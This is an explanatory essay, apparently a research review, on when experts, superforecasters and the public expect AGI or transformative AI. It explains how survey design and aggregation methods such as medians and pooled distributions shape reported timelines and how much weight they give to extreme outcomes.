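# When the public, markets and forecasters expect transformative AI, and how much weight they give to extreme outcomes

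## What is being forecast, and how to read the spread of a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes living standards, or the prospects of human survival, on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. Estimates of when it might arrive and how far it might go come from public polls, expert panels run by research institutes, betting sites and economists' growth forecasts. Share and bond prices also partly reflect what investors expect. These estimates differ, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because the sources measure different things.

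*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. On average, the economists put a 61.4% chance on "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI systems can do almost every freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, they surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, barely faster than in the previous five years. Either the respondents doubt that very capable machines make an economy grow much faster, or the median is a poor summary of what they believe.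 Checking these explanations starts with establishing exactly what the respondents were forecasting.

### Capability, adoption and consequences

An AI system can have an ability for years before many people use it, and many people can use it before it affects growth statistics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Language models largely drafted the report, and its human authors checked it. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until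 2045 may both be right.

No one knows how long the gaps between these dates will be. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, which is a good reason to treat the dates separately. That delay is a weak guide to the length of the gaps for AI, though, because AI could spread faster. Software reaches users over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own rollout.

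Karger and colleagues separated AI's capabilities from its use in their questions. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or trouble fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. They also counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as a person, which removes one common cause of delay but not the others.

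### Transformative AI, AGI and explosive growth

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test that AI could pass in several ways. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons would also qualify if it drove the transition itself.

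This definition sets a much higher bar than the everyday word "transformative" suggests. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people who encountered the definition misread it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has spelled out what it would take for advances in AI to cause change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Without an agreed test for whether such a change has happened, nobody can score a prediction of it.

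Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. The term describes what a system can do rather than its effects on the world, and each survey sets the threshold differently. Either AGI or transformative AI could arrive without the other. Karnofsky points out that AI could transform the world through a few domains, for example by speeding up an important branch of science, while remaining worse than people at much else. A company could also keep AGI in its own data centre for years, for legal or strategic reasons, with little effect on anyone's income.

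*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times the modern rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds the condition that a year's output must exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. Economists use "Singularity" for a more extreme case in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, typically so fast that output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

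Some writers define transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. Davidson notes that his colleague Ajeya Cotra takes it to mean AI that pushes world growth to 20–30% a year. By this definition, AI that cured most diseases while output grew at 5% would not qualify. An AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity would surely be a transition as large as the industrial revolution, but it would not qualify either, because output would collapse.

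So a date for one of these events can't be used as a date for another. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound almost alike, but their median dates are 69 years apart.

### Percentiles, tails and conditions

A careful forecaster has a range of outcomes in mind. Her median is the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. She thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile and a 10% chance of exceeding her 90th. The range between these two values is her 80% interval, and if she judges her own uncertainty well, outcomes should fall inside her 80% intervals four times in five. The tail is the probability she gives to outcomes far from her median, whether very early, very late,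 very large or very bad.

The ends of an 80% interval mark where the outer tenths begin, but not how far they stretch. Davidson found this problem in an expert survey of growth to 2100. Every expert was 90% confident that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year. Strictly speaking, that is consistent with a 9% chance of explosive growth, because the survey didn't let experts comment on outcomes less likely than one in ten. Davidson doubted that they thought explosive growth was that likely. Their answers fitted a bell curve well, and a bell curve would put the chance far below 1%. That is a reasonable guess about what they thought, but a few percentiles can't rule out a small extra chance of much faster growth.

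Some forecasts are also conditional, meaning they assume that something else happens first, and headlines can easily omit the condition. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the US public, included a question about AGI under a demanding definition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If most panelists do agree by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

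The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts at about 2057 or 2058. This calculation is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, but quoting 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI even odds overstates their confidence that it will arrive by then.

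The same kind of arithmetic settles part of the puzzle about growth. For the years to 2030, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting each by the average probability they gave it:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This rule holds exactly only for means, and these are medians, so the match is approximate. The economists' numbers are still consistent with each other, though that doesn't show they are right. The economists take rapid progress in AI seriously and, at the median, expect it to add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030.

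### Ten forecasters and one number

A median can also hide part of what a group believes. Suppose ten people forecast annual growth. Nine of them each give a median of 2.5% and an 80% interval from 1% to 4%, which are the economists' actual median answers for 2030. The tenth sees a 50% chance that AI causes growth of 30% and a 50% chance that growth will be as the other nine expect.

One way to combine the ten forecasts is to take the median of the ten medians, then do the same for the 10th and 90th percentiles. The result is 2.5%, with an interval from 1% to 4%, the same as if the tenth person had not answered. Even if four of the ten shared the minority view, which would put the group's average probability of 30% growth at one in five, the published numbers would not change.

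Another way is to take the mean of each person's expected value. For the tenth person that is 16.25%, halfway between 2.5% and 30%, and the mean of all ten is 3.9%. The tenth person's forecast raises the mean, but a reader can't tell this from the figure alone, because ten people who all expect a mild boom could produce the same one.

The pooled distribution averages people's probabilities for each outcome. Nine people give 30% growth practically no chance and one gives it a 50% chance, so its pooled probability is 5%. The remaining 95% of the probability is spread around 2.5% growth. The table assumes bell curves for the ordinary outcomes.

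| Way of combining | 10th percentile | Middle figure | 90th percentile | Chance of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each percentile | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | lost |
| Mean of expected values | none | 3.9% | none | lost |
| Pooled distribution | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 5% |

The pooled forecast keeps the tail, but that 5% lies above the 95th percentile, so publishing only the pooled 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would hide it almost as well as the medians do. Readers need the probability above some threshold to see it.

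Real results in this field often have this lopsided shape. RAND simulated US-style growth with AI that only assists people and with AI that replaces them entirely. Growth was faster with full replacement, by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year but a median of only 2.6. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted survey more than a decade old, asked how likely far superhuman AI would be within two years, assuming that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 10% and the mean 19%, so a minority must have answered well above the rest.

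Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts they collected in both main ways. Their headline results use the median of each percentile, which they consider more accurate because it evens out noise in individual answers. They also report pooled distributions to show disagreement, but warn that pooling can reduce accuracy, citing Ranjan and Gneiting's (2010) result that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters produces a miscalibrated one. The choice makes little difference to the economists' unconditional forecasts to 2030 (1.0% to 4.0% using medians, 0.7% to 4.6% using pooling), but it matters more where forecasters disagree. Under rapid progress, the AI experts' median 90th percentile for 2030 is 6.5%, while the 90th percentile of their pooled distribution reaches 10%, the highest value the pool allows.

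That ceiling limits what the forecasts can show about extremes. Karger and colleagues imposed it so that a few outlying answers would not swamp their measure of disagreement, which was sensible for their purpose, but it makes a forecast of 30% growth count the same as one of 10%. They also fitted a bell curve to each person's three percentiles. A bell curve with a median of 2.5% and a 90th percentile of 4% puts the probability of 30% growth at essentially zero, whatever the person actually thought. Their finding that no group forecasts anything like 30% growth is solid for the groups' central forecasts and 80% intervals, but some people in those groups may still give explosive growth a one-in-fifty chance.

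The better method depends on the purpose of the forecast. An official estimating tax revenue for 2030 loses little by using medians. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for an upheaval needs the tail of the pooled distribution, even though the pooled spread is somewhat too wide.

### What it would mean for forecasts to be too narrow

When people say that mainstream expectations of AI understate the spread of outcomes, they could mean that the central estimate is wrong, that the stated intervals are too narrow, or that the reported summary leaves out extreme outcomes that individuals do give weight to. Each of these errors needs a different test.

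If the centre is wrong, outcomes will keep landing on the same side of the medians, with AI milestones arriving earlier than forecast, for example, or growth coming in lower. Forecasters can correct this by moving the whole forecast. If the intervals are too narrow, well over a fifth of outcomes will fall outside the 80% intervals, even if the medians are about right, and these misses can fall on either side. Davidson takes explosive growth seriously but also thinks long-run stagnation is plausible, so a forecaster with a narrow interval around 2% or 3% growth may be too confident in both directions.

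If a summary drops the tail of the forecasts, anyone with the individual answers can detect this now by pooling them and comparing the result with the published figure, provided the survey allowed extreme answers. Testing the other two claims requires many forecasts that have already come due, since even a perfectly calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five. Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, so the record has to come from shorter-range questions, and we have to assume that people who misjudge next year's AI systems misjudge distant ones in a similar way.

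## When AI researchers and expert panels expect human-level AI

LEAP, the source of the 2050 estimate, is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in the summer of 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also take part. Most of the public group were active participants in earlier research, so the institute weights the group's answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for traits like age, but probably not for whatever makes people willing to keep filling in long surveys about AI.

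*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, describes the monthly surveys as a way to find out what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. Many respondents take part repeatedly, so the institute can see whether individuals have changed their minds. Respondents often disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

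### AGI dates from the spring of 2026

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in this wave, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This is a hard test, since a system that fell short in only one such occupation, such as trial lawyer, would fail. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher human standard but doesn't require success in every occupation. The two versions could produce different dates, and the summary doesn't reconcile them.

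Like the 2050 figure, the experts' other dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. They convert to overall chances in the same way:

| By the year | Experts' chance, if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts see about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 and about a two-in-five chance that it still won't exist in 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. These are all chances that a majority of the panel will agree AGI exists, and they could agree some years after the system is built.

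Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the middle expert on one question may not be the middle expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 90%, 50% and 20%. Their overall chances for 2050 are then 86%, 40% and 6%. The median, 40%, is exactly the product of the two medians because the experts rank in the same order on both questions.

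Suppose the conditional answers are shuffled, so that the expert who first said 95% now gives a conditional answer of 20%, the one who said 80% gives 90%, and the one who said 30% gives 50%. The two medians are still 80% and 50%, but the overall chances are 19%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 19%. The shortcut works if the people most confident in AGI also expect it soonest, which seems likely, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

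### How important AI will be by 2040

LEAP also asked a question that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. The forecaster Nate Silver devised a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at Level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at Level 10 ("of the epoch"). Panelists assigned a probability to AI being at each level in 2040.

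On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Transformative AI corresponds roughly to Level 9 and above, so the experts in effect gave it a combined 35% chance by 2040.

This is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference is probably statistical, because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians. The experts may also share the institute's implicit view that a system could change the world as much as agriculture did and still not be AGI, because good professionals outperform it in a few occupations. Or they may not have compared their two answers.

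The institute had asked the same question in its first wave, between June and August 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose in every group, and it rose most among the superforecasters.

| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level in 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average level in 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
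| Median year AI handles eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

These are small moves on a ten-level scale. About three-quarters of the returning participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts them among the groups that had most underestimated the previous 18 months of progress.

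The public's lower ratings are consistent with its later date in the last row of the table. The question in that row uses a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks ranked by how long they take a human expert. Panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

The public and the experts also forecast how far the benchmark would get by the end of 2026, and those forecasts are hard to reconcile with their dates for 8-hour tasks. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, a doubling in about eight months, but its median date for 8 hours was 2037, so the next doubling and a half would take more than ten years. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030, which also implies that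 progress slows abruptly.

Some of them may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. I suspect many just looked at the trend when asked about 2026 and picked a year that felt distant when asked about a distant milestone.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

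The institute has since published two more waves. Both summaries focus on what would follow from fast or slow AI progress, and neither contains a new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, from June and July. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance that growth reaches at least 10%, which is a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

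### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed many more researchers, 2,778 in all, for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it with nearly identical questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

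In 2016, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. That year moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. They put the year at 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. It would have fallen by eight if the forecast year had stayed the same.

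The 2042 forecast is also two years old and predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Still, it is not unusually early by historical standards. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median answer gave even odds of reaching a somewhat easier milestone by about 2040 to 2050.

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate matters most if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Checks on the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that traits like seniority skewed that sample, but those who replied may still have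 held different opinions from those who didn't.

Portfolio also reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. That could make the estimated date later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth scenarios than the company researchers. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

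### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, the year by which this was given a 50% chance of happening was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The gap was 69 years in 2023.

The half-century gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is very hard to make sense of. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. One LEAP author has argued that reasonable people can dispute whether the two are equivalent, and perhaps a job includes things that nobody would list as a task, such as noticing which tasks need doing. But it is difficult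 to see how that could account for half a century. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, although they think differences in definition and wording contribute.

The AI Impacts and LEAP forecasts differ in a similarly odd way. AI Impacts' milestone covers every task, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work and allows a system to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's AGI should therefore come first, but its median year is 2050, compared with 2042 for AI Impacts. Different people answered the two surveys, and the groups combined the answers differently.

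Under a looser definition, some AI researchers say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on a Romanian technology site, reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers from October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said it already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. With only 103 respondents, the percentages are rough. "A wide range" of tasks is a far lower bar than "every" occupation, and that alone could explain much of the gap between this poll's results and LEAP's.

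### Fixing the year or the probability

How AI Impacts asks for a date matters almost as much as which milestone it asks about. It asks half the respondents in how many years they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has been reached, and the other half how likely it is to be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years.

In the raw 2023 survey answers reported by Adamczewski (2024) in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, people who gave a number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 20 years away, at the median. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Asking for probabilities instead of years therefore moves the date for a 50% chance from about 2043 to about 2063.

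The difference was even larger for occupations. People who supplied years typically expected a 10% chance after 40 years and a 50% chance after 70, while people who supplied probabilities typically gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. A plausible explanation is that people shown a list of years such as 10, 20 and 40 come to see 40 years as a long time, while people asked for a 10% date imagine how the event might happen soon. Most respondents evidently had no settled forecast, since a researcher who had one would give the same forecast in both formats.

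### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gives three estimates, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To combine thousands of these answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's estimates, showing how the chance of the event rises over time. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year to produce a pooled distribution. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

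Averaging the years that respondents gave would be misleading. The mean answer for when full automation of labour becomes 90% likely was about a million years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

The curves themselves also introduce errors. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve with two adjustable parameters, which are enough to match two points exactly but not three. Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. In one example, a respondent had said there was a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, raising the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Better-fitting curves made little difference to the combined forecast, but these errors distort the tails of individual forecasts.

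Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, combined the answers about tasks and occupations, and took the median probability in each year instead of the mean. The result looks very different:

| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
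| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% year for occupations is 2116. Adamczewski's calculation came out slightly earlier.)

The bottom row has an earlier 80% date than either of the rows above it, even though it combines the same two sets of answers. This happens because taking the median discards both the minority who think automation may never come and the minority who expect it very soon. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and the mean seems preferable for anyone interested in extreme outcomes.

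His more useful suggestion is to publish the spread of opinion. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. Asked about occupations in 2080 and 2100, respondents split into two camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so a single middle date describes a view that few of them hold.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first report covered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. According to the report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

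The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), using the analogy of an election in which a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

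The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the consequences. Adapting that example, suppose an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and, because people disagree about such things, 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is the right answer because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it used absolute error, she should say 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. The same belief can therefore lead her to answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on which question she thinks she is answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably did too, because the scenarios ran to more than three pages.

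By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about votes on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a forecast of the panel's votes can still be scored. That is a fair reason, but the institute could easily have asked for the plain probability too, as titotal suggested. Without it, the 23% is weak evidence of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The later forecasts don't have this problem, because they are about what would happen *if* progress is rapid.

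Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching those capabilities by 2030 below one in 1,000. The survey had no option for AI stalling at its 2025 level. Offering only ambitious choices may have led respondents to treat fast progress as normal, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

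One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. The author also said the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities, which the importance scale handles better. Events have supported the institute's position on software, since METR's result for Mythos came less than a year after LEAP first asked the question. The part about robots is harder to defend, because forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

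### Very small chances

Question wording can have its largest effects on estimates of the least likely outcomes. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When they filled in "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author called this a problem with measuring low probabilities, not with question wording in general. Either way, it is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn how likely experts think extreme outcomes are.

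The best-known figure from the AI Impacts surveys is researchers' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey the mean was 18% and the median 10%, and about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or more. The level is uncertain, perhaps highly so, because respondents answered in percentages, and people who think in percentages tend to choose round numbers like 5 and 10. The rise from a median of 5% a year earlier is harder to dismiss, because the two surveys used nearly the same questions.

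## What opinion polls show about the public's expectations

In polls of representative samples, large parts of the public expect human-level AI within a few years or expect it never to come, depending on the question. Few people seem to expect it in the distant future. These polls only partly support the common belief that ordinary people think AI will change the world slowly, if at all. LEAP's public panel fits that belief, since it expects slower progress than LEAP's experts do.

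### When people expect human-level AI

The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with nationally representative samples of Americans. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute ran the survey again in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no newer dates.

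Another US survey, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 49% of people expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute calls the first group a majority, though it is slightly less than half. Yet when the polling firm Public First (2025) asked about AGI, only about 21% of Americans expected it before the end of the decade. In a separate poll, Public First found that 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

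The fullest set of answers comes from a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited to take part between June and October 2024, 1,026 did. Respondents said whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each of six developments, and those who answered "will" then chose a time band for when it would happen. The table gives the answers for four of the six developments.

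| AI will lead to | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 5% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3% | 6% | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 9% | 19% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 7% | 14% | 16% | 4% | 60% |

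Of the Swedes surveyed, 72% said machines would never match humans at every job. Among the 28% who expected this to happen, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. AI researchers asked in the same year gave a close date for human-level AI, 2042, so the big difference between the two groups is the share of Swedes who said "never". Fors Connolly and colleagues write that Swedes project AGI to be more than 20 years away, but only 5% chose that answer.

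The public has also given earlier dates than experts in the past. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a study in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, while the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. In GovAI's own survey, Americans put the chance of such AI within ten years at 54%. Respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than other respondents, but still earlier ones than AI researchers did.

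### Why the dates are so far apart

These answers probably don't all describe one settled public view. The AIMS median for AGI was two years away. LEAP's public panel doesn't expect AI to reliably manage eight-hour software tasks until 2037, and a system that can't do that would fail almost any definition of AGI.

One likely cause is that respondents supply their own meanings for the terms. AIMS respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although researchers often use the two terms to mean much the same thing. Many people may take "general" to mean an AI that can talk about anything, which ChatGPT already could in 2023. Questions in everyday language have the same problem. Ipsos asks people in 30 countries whether AI products will profoundly change their daily life in the next three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Someone could agree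 because they expect to use a chatbot every morning.

Some respondents also believe that the event has already happened. YouGov's regular question about robots, as recorded by Our World in Data, includes the option that most robots have "already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". Such answers can lower the median considerably. For example, if 30 people in 100 say AGI exists today, 25 say it is five years away, 20 say 20 years and 25 say never, the median is five years. If the pollster excludes the first 30, assuming they meant today's chatbots, the median rises to 20 years.

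Leaving out the people who say "never" has the opposite effect. In the Swedish survey, the median answer about jobs is "never" among all respondents, but 11 to 15 years among those who expect the change to happen at all. A headline date is close to meaningless unless the pollster says whose answers were included.

Rounding also makes medians unstable. People asked how many years away something is tend to say 2, 5, 10 or 20, so the median usually lands on one of those numbers. If 51% of respondents say five years or less and the rest say ten or more, the median is five, but it rises to ten if just 2% of respondents switch from five to ten. The AIMS medians for human-level AI and superintelligence may be identical because of rounding, so they don't show that people expect the two to arrive together.

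Answer options can also hide differences between people who expect late dates. In a 2025 survey of US voters, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked when AI would be able to do various things. Apart from "never" and "not sure", the latest answer was ten years or more, so someone who expects a capability in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2200 must give the same answer. The survey also tested what voters knew about existing systems, and only 24% got at least 12 of 16 items right. People who are wrong about what AI can do now have less to go on when predicting what it will do in ten years.

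Public perceptions of today's AI don't reliably follow its progress. Gallup (2026) found that more Americans than before rated AI as about as good as people at several tasks, rather than better, even though AI had improved a great deal on measures such as METR's software tests.

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison is between two polls on when AI will have feelings. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median estimate for sentient AI was five years away. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked a representative sample of 825 US adults about AI with "subjective experience". They first explained that such AI would perceive and feel things from its own point of view, then asked each person for several dates or several probabilities. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050, 26 years away.

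This suggests that careful questions produce later dates, though the two surveys differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Providing a definition probably isn't enough to produce later dates, because GovAI's respondents also saw one and still put the chance of human-level AI within a decade above 50%. To separate the causes, a pollster would have to randomly assign different versions of the question to people in the same sample.

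### Jobs and the economy

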